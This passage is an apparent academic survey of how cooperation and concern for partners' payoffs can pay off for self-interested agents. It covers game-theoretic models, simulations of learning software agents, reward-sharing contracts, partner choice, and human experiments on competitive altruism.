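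Living Economics, a teaching site, likewise concludes from Frank's work that the high payoffs of consistently honest people create an opportunity for cheats. People with a conscience earn far more than the 0 that everyone gets in a population of cheats, but once the proportions of the two types have settled, they earn no more than the cheats do. The first person with a conscience would also gain nothing from it, because there would be nobody else with one to recognise.

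### Looking concerned without being so

An obvious objection to both Gauthier and Frank is that the best choice is to seem trustworthy and cheat anyway. Among partners who help only those they trust, an open cheat gets 0, an honest agent gets 2 and a successful pretender gets 3. If the honest agent is always recognised and the pretence works in a fraction f of meetings, the pretender averages 3f, which exceeds the honest agent's 2 only when the pretence works more than two times in three.

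One reply is that some signs of a conscience, such as blushing, are involuntary. If the simplest way to produce these signs is to have a conscience, an agent that wants to be trusted has to feel guilt too. The strength of this reply depends on how good people are at acting, and con artists act well enough to make a living from it.

Another reply is that faking trustworthiness stops working when too many agents do it. If a share p of the agents who show a sign of trustworthiness are honest, helping one of them earns 3p − 1 on average, so partners do better to ignore the sign when p is below a third. This limits what pretenders can gain, but honest agents lose their partners' trust at the same point.

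A third reply, by analogy with animal signals, is that people with a conscience could lose nothing by showing a sign of it, provided that anyone faking the sign would lose a lot. Biologists had long held that animal signals stay honest because animals lose something substantial by sending them. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed cases in which animals lose nothing by sending honest signals, even though their interests conflict. The signals stay honest because an animal would lose by sending a false one.

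The loss needed to deter faking depends on the pretender's alternatives. An agent that could acquire a real conscience gains 1 by pretending instead, so a loss above 1 is enough to make honesty its best choice. A confirmed cheat would otherwise get 0, so it would accept a loss of up to 3 to fake the sign. If everyone can show the sign without loss, it can't be informative in a one-shot dilemma, because every selfish player wants to be taken for a cooperator.

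The economists Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin modelled populations in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Sophistication itself reduces an agent's payoff, but in some meetings it lets the agent mislead less sophisticated partners about what it wants and intends. In the other meetings, both sides see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin found that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from exploiting a partner is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

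In the donation game that gain is 1. If deception works in half of all meetings, and the deceiver cooperates in the other half, the ability to deceive is worth having only if it reduces the deceiver's payoff by less than 0.5 per meeting. The case for concern therefore survives the possibility of faking, unless faking is reliable and reduces the faker's payoff only slightly. When partners cannot detect concern at all, selfishness prevails again, as it did in the production game.

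### How a plain weight can make an agent conditional

Constrained maximisers and people with a conscience cooperate conditionally because their inventors defined them that way. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) start with simpler agents, each of which puts a fixed weight on its partner's payoff, written in the share form as β. The two players know both weights, meet once, and play a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs weighted in this way.

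If the partner cooperates, the agent values cooperating at R, since both players get R. It values defecting at (1 − β)T + βS. Cooperating is better when

β > (T − R)/(T − S).

If the partner defects, the agent values cooperating at (1 − β)S + βT and defecting at P. Cooperating is better when

β > (P − S)/(T − S).

The first threshold is the weight at which an agent stops exploiting cooperators, and the second is the weight at which it starts helping defectors. Together they divide agents into four types:

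- An unconditional defector is below both thresholds.
- An unconditional cooperator is above both.
- A conditional cooperator is above the first and below the second, so it prefers to do what its partner does.
- A conditional defector is above the second and below the first, so it prefers to do the opposite of what its partner does.

A single game can't have both conditional types, because that would require each threshold to be lower than the other.

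With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds for β are 0.1 and 0.2, equivalent to α = 1/9 and 1/4. An agent with β = 0.15 values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and exploiting a cooperator at 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, so it returns cooperation. It values helping a defector at 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 and mutual defection at 1, so it defects against a selfish partner. The next table shows the payoffs an agent actually receives from partners with each weight.

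| Agent's β | Partner's β is 0 | Partner's β is 0.15 | Partner's β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 4.5, if they coordinate | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An agent with the moderate weight loses no points against selfish partners and can earn 3.5 extra points from partners with the same weight. A selfish agent can't earn those points through foresight, because these partners defect on anyone whose weight is too low. If the two agents coordinate on cooperation, a selfish agent that faked a weight of 0.15 would need to succeed in more than 87.5% of meetings to earn more than an agent that really had it, because a successful fake gains 0.5 points and being found out loses 3.5.

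Two agents with β = 0.15 may still both defect, because defecting is the best reply for an agent that expects the other to defect. Mutual defection is therefore also an equilibrium, and it gives each agent only 1. Their concern has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, which has a third equilibrium where each agent cooperates with probability 1/2 and averages 2.625.

### Why the donation game leaves no room for this type

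In the donation game, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both thresholds equal c/(b + c), which is 1/4 in the running example. An agent whose concern is below 1/4 defects against everyone, and one whose concern is above 1/4 helps everyone, including selfish partners it can see will exploit it.

A conditional cooperator can exist only when the first threshold is lower than the second, which requires T − R to be less than P − S. T − R is what an agent gives up by cooperating with a cooperator, and P − S is what it gives up by cooperating with a defector. These are 0.5 and 1 in the last example, but both are 1 in the donation game, so the condition fails there. Cooperating must become more worthwhile when the partner also cooperates, which means the two players' actions must be strategic complements, as they had to be for concern to raise an agent's earnings in the production game.

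An agent with a fixed weight on its partner's payoff therefore cannot cooperate conditionally in the donation game. To do so, it could use a weight that depends on its partner's weight or conduct, as in intrinsic reciprocity, or follow a rule such as Gauthier's.

### Populations in which the weight evolves

Salahshour and Couzin simulated 10,000 agents that met in random pairs, with T = 5, P = 1, S = 0 and various values of R. Agents with higher actual payoffs had more offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's β, except for one in a thousand, which received a random value between 0 and 1. All agents were selfish at the start of every simulation. Cooperation evolved when R was above 4, the point at which conditional cooperators become possible, and defectors took over when R was below 4.

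When R was above 4, no weight won permanently, and the population cycled. This follows from the payoff table and the assumption, used in the main simulations, that a pair with more than one equilibrium plays the mixed-strategy one. Two agents with β = 0.15 therefore average 2.625 when R = 4.5. An unconditional cooperator gets 4.5 from the same partners, so unconditional cooperators become more common. Once there are many of them, selfish agents get 5 from each and multiply. Conditional cooperators then do best, because they withhold help from the selfish agents and still cooperate with the remaining cooperators.

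The weight that earns an agent the most therefore depends on whom it is likely to meet. Salahshour and Couzin obtained similar results for the prisoner's dilemma when agents used other rules for choosing among equilibria, and when agents on a grid played only with their neighbours.

They also simulated two easier games:

- In a snowdrift game with T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, the population ended up just above the first threshold, which is 0.5 when R = 3. An agent with less concern risks costly clashes in which both sides defect, and one with more is consistently exploited by selfish partners.
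- In a stag hunt with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, unconditional cooperators took over completely. They continued to dominate when T rose from 3 to 4, even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma in that range.

All of this assumes that agents know each other's weights exactly. Salahshour and Couzin call this assumption crucial. They suggest that reputation, language or visible traits could make it reasonable in small groups, and leave uncertainty about partners to future research. The agents also can't misrepresent their weights, so the simulations can't show whether conditional cooperators would survive among convincing pretenders.

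### Contracts that exchange shares of reward

Binding agreements remove the need to know what a partner is thinking. Thomas Hobbes proposed them in the seventeenth century, with a sovereign to enforce them, and Gauthier presents them as the egoist's natural remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that enforcement has costs that egoists would rather avoid.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, study one such agreement, the reward-sharing contract of their 2023 paper. Each of n agents keeps a share s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, each one's final reward is

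s × own earnings + (1 − s) × partner's earnings.

In the donation game, helping lowers the agent's earnings by c and raises its partner's by b, so its final reward changes by −sc + (1 − s)b. Helping pays when s is less than b/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, this is the same 75% limit as in the earlier paper. These are the final rewards when each keeps 70%:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
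|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0.2, 1.8 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and two cooperators still get 2 each, as they would without the exchange, because what they give away equals what they receive. Neither agent needs to care about the other or judge the other's character. Each has a sufficient selfish reason to sign, since it expects 2 with the contract and 0 without it. The contract is worth having as long as enforcing it reduces each agent's payoff by less than 2 per round.

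An agent could do this alone. Suppose it irrevocably assigns 40% of its earnings to its partner and receives no share in return. Helping costs the partner 1 and earns the agent 3, of which the partner receives 1.2, so a selfish partner helps. The agent doesn't help back and finishes with 1.8, while the partner finishes with 0.2. Any share above a third is enough to make a selfish partner help, so a selfish agent can keep almost 2 per round by assigning slightly more than a third of its earnings.

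The required share is hard to calculate when there are more agents and they can do more than help or defect. Willis and colleagues estimated it using learning programs as agents in three simulated worlds. In one, up to seven agents harvest apples from patches that regrow more slowly as fewer apples remain, and never regrow once bare. When the agents pursued only their own rewards, groups of two to four kept the patches alive, but groups of five to seven stripped them.

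The researchers then had groups of selfish programs exchange larger and larger shares of their rewards. In one of the seven-agent worlds, total reward averaged over five training runs was 208 when agents kept 46% of what they earned, 295 when they kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. Exchanging more than that brought no further improvement. An agent that keeps 29% and receives about 12% of what each of the others earns has the same incentives as one with an α of 0.4 towards every partner. Because the exchange only moves reward between agents, the average agent's reward rose by the same proportion as the group's.

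But the researchers imposed the exchange on all the agents, and in a large group an individual might do better by refusing. An example that Gauthier uses for another purpose shows why. Each of ten people can pay $5 for something that benefits all ten by $1 each. If everyone pays, each gains $5, and if nobody does, each gets nothing. A contract under which each person keeps less than 20% of their earnings makes it worthwhile for those who sign to pay. If nine people sign, they gain $4 each, and the tenth gains $9 without paying anything. Signing is then also a dilemma, unless the contract takes effect only when all ten have signed, in which case anyone who refuses gives up the $5 they would have gained.

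## Software agents that adjust their attitude to a partner across changing games

Salahshour and Couzin's agents could see each other's weights, and a contract bound the agents of Willis and colleagues. Agents that meet repeatedly may not need visible weights or a contract if they can work out each other's weights from past moves. Steven Damer and Maria Gini, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, designed self-interested software agents that do this while the game keeps changing.

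### A new game at every meeting

In Damer and Gini (2008), *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, the same two agents play each other repeatedly, with a new game each round. Each agent has 16 possible actions, so there are 256 possible outcomes, and a computer draws both agents' payoffs for each outcome at random from between 0 and 1. The agents see all the payoffs, choose at the same time, and then see each other's choice.

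When the game changes, the same action may help the partner in one game and hurt it in the next, so Tit for Tat has no consistently cooperative action to copy. *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019) rejects treating a high payoff as a sign of goodwill instead, because the partner chose without knowing what the agent would do and the good result may have been an accident.

The agent learns more from its partner's choice by comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose the partner expects a particular move from the agent and has two good replies. One gives the partner 0.70 and the agent 0.30, and the other gives the partner 0.68 and the agent 0.60. A selfish partner takes the first, so a partner that gives up 0.02 to get the agent 0.30 more must put a weight of at least 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07, on the agent's payoff.

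### How the method works

Damer and Gini call the weight α an agent's "attitude" and keep it between −1 and 1. In each game, an agent takes these steps:

1. It estimates the partner's attitude from the partner's earlier moves.
2. It sets its own attitude 0.1 above that estimate, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.
3. It multiplies the partner's payoffs by its own attitude and adds them to its own payoffs in the table. It does the same for the partner, using the estimated attitude.
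4. It finds a Nash equilibrium of this modified game and plays its part in it.
5. It receives its payoff from the original table and uses the partner's move to improve the estimate.

Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, explain the limits in step 2. An agent with a negative attitude would lower its own score by taking revenge, and two agents with attitudes above 1 could each try to make the other take the larger payoff.

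In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, step 3 gives the agent these values:

| Agent's attitude | Both help | Only the agent helps | Only the partner helps | Neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0 |

The agent starts to prefer helping at the same threshold as before, 1/3. Because it adds 0.1 to its estimate of its partner's attitude, it helps once that estimate is above about 0.23.

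The partner's attitude is hard to estimate because its move also depends on what it believes about the agent's attitude and on which equilibrium it picks, and a random game of this size has about eight equilibria. The agent in Damer and Gini (2010), *Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games*, estimates all three with a method called a particle filter. It starts with 400 guesses, each of which combines an attitude, a belief and a way of picking equilibria. The guessed attitudes centre on 0. After each game, the agent multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the partner's actual move under that guess. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it draws a new set close to them.

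An agent can't rely on asking its partner's attitude, though that would be easier, because an indifferent partner gains by claiming a positive attitude, at the expense of anyone who believes it. The agent also has to consider which equilibrium to play. When both agents in the 2008 simulations picked an equilibrium at random, cooperation failed, and agents with lower attitudes earned more.

### What a positive attitude earns

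Damer and Gini first measured payoffs when both agents knew each other's attitudes, averaging over 1,000 random games. Two selfish agents earned 0.80 each per game, two with attitudes of 0.2 earned 0.87, and two with attitudes of 1 earned 0.90. A weight of 0.2 on both sides thus brought 70% of the gain from full concern. Small weights are enough for favours like the one in the earlier example, where one agent gives up little and the other gains a lot, and a table of 256 outcomes is likely to contain some.

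These figures compare pairs of agents with the same attitude, so they don't show what one agent gains by changing its own. An agent's payoff depended mainly on its partner's attitude, and being selfish generally earned it slightly more. But Damer (2011), in *Cooperation between Self-Interested Agents in Normal Form Games*, reports that when the partner's attitude was 1, an agent gained by raising its own from 0 to 0.1. The 2008 report found that a slightly positive attitude could benefit the agent even when the partner was indifferent. One possible reason is that agents with opposed interests have to randomise to stay unpredictable, and a little concern for the partner makes it easier for a pair to settle on a good outcome. Damer and Gini did observe that cooperating agents play more predictably.

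This advantage depends on the kind of game. When each player had only two actions, an agent did slightly better with an attitude of 0. When payoffs were drawn from a bell curve instead of being spread evenly, there was less room for cooperation and more temptation to defect. Damer and Gini chose 16 actions and evenly spread payoffs partly because these make cooperation more straightforward, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.90 comes from a setting that favours cooperation.

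### How quickly two agents reach cooperation

When two agents that didn't know each other's attitudes both followed the 0.1 rule, they took about 30 games to reach roughly what two fully cooperative agents earn per game. If they could read each other perfectly and started at 0, each would move 0.1 above the other's last attitude in every game, and both would reach 1 after ten games. They take longer because their estimates are imperfect. Even if the pair gained nothing from the rule in the first 30 games, each agent would earn about 87 points over 100 games, compared with 80 for an agent in a selfish pair.

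Damer and Gini also tried other margins from −0.5 to 0.5, with both agents always using the same one. Every margin of zero or above produced cooperation and higher payoffs. With a negative margin, each agent aims for an attitude slightly below the other's, which drives both towards 0. A margin of exactly zero may work because an agent at the minimum can't go lower, so errors in its estimate can only push its attitude up. A larger margin brings cooperation sooner but gives more away to a selfish partner. Damer and Gini chose 0.1 because it limits the potential loss but still produces full cooperation.

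They ran other experiments with partners whose attitudes stayed fixed at random values. The agent used its estimate of the partner's attitude to predict the partner's next move, then played whatever earned it the most against that prediction, without reciprocating. It came close to the best possible payoff after 10 to 20 games. These experiments show that a selfish agent can quickly learn a partner's attitude and profit from knowing it, but they don't show that reciprocating is profitable against such partners. Damer and Gini (2011), in *Friend or Foe?*, found that predictions also became accurate after 15 to 20 games when two reciprocating agents were learning about each other.

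The agent could also follow a partner whose attitude drifted a little from game to game, but sudden changes were harder. If the partner had more than a 5% chance per game of switching to a new random attitude, the agent could learn nothing useful. At 5%, a partner keeps the same attitude for 20 games on average, which is about how long the agent needs to learn it.

### How much an exploiter can take

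Suppose the partner is always selfish and the agent estimates this correctly. The agent's attitude is then 0.1, so for any given move by the partner, it gives up some of its own payoff only if the partner gains at least ten times as much. No payoff exceeds 1, so the agent gives up at most 0.1 per game in this way, and usually much less. In the donation game it gives up nothing, because 0.1 is below the threshold of 1/3.

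The agent keeps giving this small gift because it always tries to be a little nicer than its partner. Damer and Gini acknowledge that it never concludes that cooperation is impossible. Damer estimates that a partner that ignores these gifts does slightly better than it would against an indifferent agent. A partner that returned them would do better still, since two cooperative agents average 0.90.

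A partner that cooperates first and exploits later can take more. Once the agent's attitude has reached 1, it will accept a loss as large as its partner's gain, possibly nearly a whole point in one game, until its estimate of the partner's attitude falls. A single defection in the donation game is inconsistent with any attitude above 1/3, so an agent there would notice at once, but one move in a random game is rarely so clear. In the 2010 simulations of two reciprocating agents, the method also assumed that attitudes drift by about 0.1 per game, so it might be slow to recognise a sudden betrayal. Damer and Gini did not measure the losses from such a betrayal.

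Damer points out that a careful exploiter could avoid openly betraying the agent by looking for actions that seem generous but don't reduce its own payoff in the current game. The model also can't detect a partner that cooperates when the stakes are low and defects when they are high, because it doesn't keep track of debt. A partner could help in 19 games worth a point each and then defect in one worth 100. This problem could not arise in the experiments because all the payoffs came from the same range.

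### What selfish foresight would have to do instead

The attitude lets the agent carry cooperation from one game to the next. After 20 games, the agent can use this single number to roughly predict what its partner will do in a game that neither has seen before, and to identify which of its own 16 actions the partner is likely to recognise as cooperative. DiGiovanni and colleagues' agents used one weight in many games to reduce complexity, but here a separate habit for each game would be useless because no game is repeated.

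A selfish agent with foresight would have to predict how each of its 16 actions would affect its partner's behaviour in games that the computer has not yet drawn. Damer and Gini's agent avoids this calculation and doesn't even choose the most profitable reply to the move it expects. Damer describes its choice as a way of signalling a cooperative attitude, but admits that forming a prediction and then discarding it seems wasteful.

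He and Gini also developed a selfish method that does use the prediction. It looks for the action that earns the most if the prediction is right, while limiting the loss if it is wrong. Damer notes in *Identifying and Responding to Cooperative Actions in General-sum Normal Form Games* that this method can't cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because it never chooses a dominated action. But the method considers only the current game, so its failure is evidence against short-sighted selfishness, not against selfishness that plans ahead.

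Damer describes an alternative approach in which an agent treats its partner's help as evidence of patience rather than of a positive attitude. A selfish but patient partner accepts a loss now because it expects help later. The agent could also store patience as a single number and use it from game to game. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the games vary. If one refusal would end the relationship for good, a selfish partner compares what it would lose by doing a favour with the value of all future cooperation, regardless of how much the agent gains. A partner with a positive attitude is more willing to help when the agent gains more.

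The case for selfish planning is stronger when each player can see exactly what the other's choices do. In Damer's Gift Exchange game, players take turns choosing from a public list of outcomes, each with a fixed payoff for both, so neither has to guess the other's intentions. Against a partner that learns from experience, the best simple strategy is to treat one outcome as acceptable, choose it whenever the partner does, and punish any other choice. The acceptable outcome can heavily favour the agent. In an endless game, the agent's payoff can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible, but two agents that both play this way do badly. Like the coercive learner of McAvoy and colleagues, the agent needs to know its partner's payoffs only to judge what the partner will accept.

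The experiments with changing games never pair a reciprocating agent with a selfish agent that plans ahead. A planner that knew the 0.1 rule could act cooperatively until its partner's attitude reached 1, then stop cooperating in the last game. The reciprocating agent would still help in that game. Its designers gave it concern for its partner for selfish reasons, and Damer writes in *An Approach to Cooperation in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that a rational agent cooperates mainly to induce reciprocation. But its rule ignores how many games remain, so its concern persists even when its partner can no longer reciprocate. The planner's gain would depend on how well it could predict how its partner revises its estimates, which is much harder to learn than a single weight.

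## Agents that can choose and leave their partners

Damer and Gini's agents had to play each other in every game, however badly one treated the other. If agents can refuse or leave a partner, an agent's total earnings depend on which partners accept it and how long they stay. A partner that earns too little will go elsewhere, so even a purely selfish agent needs to know its partner's payoff to make sure it is enough to keep that partner.

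### What leaving changes

In the tournament models, the continuation probability w was fixed. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard assumption. When partners can leave, the agent's own conduct affects w.

Leaving can be a weak punishment, though. Suppose that in the donation game (b = 3, c = 1) every new partner helps at first and leaves anyone who defects. An agent without a partner spends s rounds on average looking for another. An agent that exploits one partner after another earns 3 points every 1 + s rounds, while one that stays and cooperates earns 2 points every round. Cooperating earns more when

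3/(1 + s) < 2, which simplifies to s > 1/2.

If new partners are available at once and know nothing about the agent's past, a self-interested agent should keep exploiting them. The threat that a partner will leave deters exploitation only if the exploiter would have trouble finding another, either because the search takes time or because potential partners can tell that it exploits others and turn it down.

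### The investment game

Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues (2022), in *Policy search with rare significant events*, studied a game in which partners turn agents down before play starts. Two players each announce an investment. Each then accepts or refuses the other, and both receive nothing from the meeting if either refuses. If both accept, a player that invests x with a partner that invests y receives

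a·x + b·y − x²/2.

The first term is the return on the player's own investment, the second is its gain from its partner's investment, and the last is what it loses by investing. With a = b = 1, the payoffs for investments of 1 and 2 are as follows, with the agent's payoff listed first.

| | Partner invests 1 | Partner invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent invests 1** | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 1 |
| **Agent invests 2** | 1, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

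This is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the investment from 1 to 2 lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1, whatever the partner does. A selfish agent that can't lose its partner therefore invests 1. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of α invests 1 + α. Showing this weight to a selfish partner would not make the partner invest more, because here, unlike in the production game, one player's investment doesn't change the return on the other's.

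When partners can refuse an agent, it can earn more by investing more. Suppose that all partners invest 2, that they always accept an agent that also invests 2, and that they accept an agent that invests 1 with probability f. If the agent has one chance to find a partner, the low investment earns 2.5f on average and the high one earns 2. The high investment therefore earns more if partners refuse a low investor more than 20% of the time. If a refused low investor can instead pair with another low investor and earn 1.5, the high investment earns more only if partners refuse low investors more than half the time.

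More chances to find a partner help the low investor, because it needs only one to accept it. The next table assumes that the low investor has no alternative if every partner rejects it and that approaching a partner doesn't reduce its payoff.

| Partners the agent can approach | Share of approaches partners must refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 98% |

Occasional pickiness is therefore useless against an agent with many opportunities. The partners in the simulations of Ecoffet and colleagues were completely consistent. Each willing partner had a fixed investment and accepted only agents that invested at least as much. An agent that invests x can then get no partner better than one that also invests x, which gives it at most

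2x − x²/2.

This is 1.5 for an investment of 1, 2 for an investment of 2, and 1.5 for an investment of 3. A selfish agent that understands the rule therefore invests 2, as an agent with α = 1 would, and earns the same. Here the partners' standards, rather than concern for their payoffs, lead the selfish agent to invest that much.

The agent must also be willing to turn partners down and keep looking. Suppose a partnership lasts L rounds, with the payoffs above in each round, and finding a partner that invests 2 takes s rounds, while low investors find one another immediately. The high investor averages 2L/(L + s) per round and the low investor 1.5, so the high investor earns more only if L is more than three times s. Ecoffet and colleagues cite similar conditions from theoretical biology: an agent should be demanding if it will meet many possible partners and partnerships last a long time.

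### Whether selfish learners find the higher investment

Ecoffet and colleagues set a and b to 5, which multiplies the best investments by 5 and the payoffs by 25. Two partners that invest 10 earn 50 each, and two that invest 5 earn 37.5 each. A program trained to maximize only its own payoff had to learn how much to invest and which partners to accept. It could form one partnership per episode.

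The researchers compared two learning methods. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, tests whole sets of behavioural settings and moves towards those that scored best over an episode. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses recent rewards to estimate which way to adjust its settings. When every partner would cooperate on some terms, both methods came close to the maximum, with median payoffs between 45.6 and 47.6.

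In the next experiment, nine partners in ten refused whatever the agent offered. The episodes were longer, so the agent still met about 100 willing partners if it kept looking. CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, but PPO averaged 35.7 with a large neural network and 24.9 with a small one. The PPO learners invested less, and many of those with the small network accepted any partner. Both PPO averages are below the 37.5 that two low investors earn together.

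PPO had opportunities to cooperate, but most of its meetings paid nothing, which gave it little information about how to improve. A selfish learner can therefore fail to learn to cooperate even when cooperating is in its interest. An agent that started with α = 1 would invest 10 without having to learn to, though it would still have to learn which partners to refuse. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test such an agent. The partners in their simulations also never learned, so the results don't show whether demanding partners would stay demanding if they could learn.

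### Networks in which agents drop their neighbours

In *Effects of parity, sympathy and reciprocity in increasing social welfare*, Sen, Crawford and colleagues (2020) asked when a self-interested agent maximises its cumulative payoff by considering its partners' payoffs. They gave agents different kinds of concern for their partners and let them cut ties.

The simulations had 100 agents on a network, each with about four neighbours at the start. In each of 250 rounds, every agent started a game with a random neighbour and moved first, and the neighbour saw that move before replying. They played a donation game, in which a helper gave up c = 0.1, about 2% of the b = 5.1 its partner gained. Agents predicted each neighbour's behaviour from its past moves.

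There were six types of agent:

- Selfish agents valued only their own payoff.
- Sympathetic agents weighted both payoffs equally, which corresponds to α = 1, and always helped.
- Parity agents valued their own payoff but disliked any difference between the two.
- Strict reciprocators added the partner's payoff to their own if the partner helped and subtracted it if the partner defected.
- Considerate reciprocators did the same but subtracted only half as much, which was enough to make them help first.
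- Mixed agents combined all these considerations.

After round 100, agents could change their connections each round. An agent asked its favourite neighbour to recommend someone and connected to the recommended agent if the expected value of playing with it exceeded a threshold. It could also drop its least valued neighbour if the expected value of playing with that neighbour was at or below the threshold. These values include the agent's concern for others, so a sympathetic agent may stay with a selfish one that exploits it. The sympathetic agent receives −0.1 and the selfish one 5.1, but the sympathetic agent weights both payoffs equally and values the outcome at 2.5. It can therefore drop the selfish agent only if the threshold is at least 2.5.

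Sen and colleagues also calculated the expected total payoffs over 250 rounds for populations containing all six types. The table lists the payoffs for three of the types. In the unequal populations, one type makes up 90% and each of the others 2%.

| Population | Threshold | Selfish | Sympathetic | Considerate reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −1 | 431 | 2,069 | 1,655 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 1,066 | 2,683 | 2,281 |
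| Equal shares | 3 | 171 | 2,668 | 2,213 |
| 90% sympathetic | −1 | 2,297 | 2,249 | 2,400 |
| 90% sympathetic | 0.5 | 2,373 | 2,453 | 2,432 |
| 90% sympathetic | 3 | 919 | 2,481 | 2,453 |
| 90% selfish | −1 | 51 | 203 | 198 |
| 90% selfish | 0.5 | 801 | 611 | 1,589 |
| 90% selfish | 3 | 20 | 1,821 | 1,630 |

At a threshold of −1, no agent leaves its partner. Sympathetic agents still do well in the equal population, because their help leads parity agents and strict reciprocators to help them back. Those two types otherwise defect against each other and against their own type. At a threshold of 3, sympathetic agents leave selfish ones as soon as they can, and selfish agents earn almost nothing after round 100 in any population.

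The threshold of 0.5 is dangerous for sympathetic agents among selfish ones. Selfish agents drop each other, because mutual defection is worth 0 to them, but they keep their sympathetic neighbours, who don't leave. With 900 selfish agents and 20 sympathetic ones, each sympathetic agent faces about 45 exploiters per round. It loses only 0.1 points each time it helps one, or about 4.5 points per round. If it lost 1 point each time, as in the running example, it would lose about 45 per round. Considerate reciprocators avoid these losses by refusing to help agents that never help them.

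The low cost of helping also explains much of sympathetic agents' success elsewhere. A sympathetic agent earns 203 when 90% of agents are selfish and nobody can leave. With b = 3 and c = 1, it would lose an average of 0.7 per game even if every unselfish agent helped it. Sen and colleagues also ran simulations with b = 5.5 and c = 0.5 and found the same ranking of types in mixed communities, but the cost of helping was still low.

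The selfish agents are also weak opponents, because they are short-sighted. In the same population of mostly selfish agents, if no one could leave, a far-sighted selfish agent that knew everyone's type could exploit the sympathetic agents, cooperate with the types that return help, and defect against the selfish ones. It would earn about 250, compared with 203 for a sympathetic agent and 51 for a short-sighted selfish one.

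The calculations assume that all agents start out connected to each other and cut all unwanted ties at once, and their results don't always match the simulations. When considerate reciprocators shared a network with equal numbers of sympathetic, parity and selfish agents, they earned the most, although the calculations put sympathetic agents ahead of them in an equal population. The results also depend on the game. In the "battle of the sexes", where two players want to match each other's choice but prefer different options, strict reciprocators came first in mixed communities. In an earlier version by Nanda Kumar, Crawford and Sen, *Effects of Parity, Sympathy and Reciprocity in Increasing Social Welfare*, sympathetic agents came first in that game.

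### Biological markets and competitive generosity

Biologists use biological market theory to explain cooperation between animals that can choose their partners. Individuals offer one another goods or services, and each prefers the partner that offers it the most. *Biological trade and markets* contrasts choosing partners with "partner control", in which an animal influences a partner it already has, as Tit for Tat does. The two overlap because leaving a partner imposes much the same loss on it as staying and defecting.

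When individuals can choose their partners, they have a reason to be more generous than their rivals. Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, argued that altruism can escalate under these conditions if individuals differ in generosity. According to *Why humans might help strangers*, helpers may benefit just from being chosen for a partnership that benefits both sides, without anyone having to give something up to repay them. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, distinguish this from indirect reciprocity, in which an observer gives something up to reward a person who helped someone else.

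A partnership of ten cooperative rounds in the donation game is worth 20 points. An agent that gives up 1 point on an extra act of help therefore finds it worthwhile if it raises the agent's chance of being chosen by more than 5 percentage points. But rivals can make the same calculation, and competition between them can use up the gain from the partnership. If two agents each give up 10 points to win the same partner and have an equal chance of success, neither gains anything on average.

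In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, Barclay (2007) reports an experiment with Willer on whether people compete to be more generous than others. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes the design. Two people could each donate between $0 and $10, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person then played with one of the two. In one condition, the third person chose which one. In the other two, chance decided, and the third person knew what each had donated in only one of them. People gave more when the third person could choose between them than when that person could only observe them.

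Generosity of this kind can also raise earnings. In *It Pays to be Nice* (2021), researchers measured how cooperative each subject was, then randomly assigned them to repeated prisoner's dilemmas with or without mutual partner choice. Subjects who didn't find a partner sat out the period. In three experiments, partner choice let cooperators do better than free riders, and cooperators missed fewer periods. Sylwester and Roberts also found that cooperators profited from being chosen, in *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games*. But a selfish person who foresaw the competition for partners would have cooperated too.

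### What an instrumental helper loses

Partners may care about why someone helps as well as how much they help. In *Efficiency Recalibrates Social‐Emotional Trade‐Offs Behind Partner Choice in Direct Reciprocity*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 50 people 25 yuan each and asked them to choose which one of two benefactors to repay. Both benefactors had apparently spent the same amount to shorten a painful stimulation. The "strategic" benefactor knew that the participant could repay the favour, while the "altruistic" one believed that repayment was impossible. A computer determined the benefactors' decisions.

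The researchers also varied whether each yuan repaid was worth 1 or 3 yuan to the benefactor. Participants were 46 percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic benefactor when that person had the higher rate than when the strategic one did. Starting from equal rates, tripling the altruistic benefactor's rate raised the chance of choosing that person by 16 points, and tripling the strategic one's rate lowered it by 30. Participants therefore considered the rate as well as sincerity, and a strategic benefactor could win back partners when repayments were worth more to that benefactor.

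Participants rated their gratitude about 19 points higher towards the altruistic benefactor and their sense of obligation 12 points higher towards the strategic one. Both feelings can lead people to repay a favour, so a strategic benefactor may get something back even from a partner who recognises the motive.

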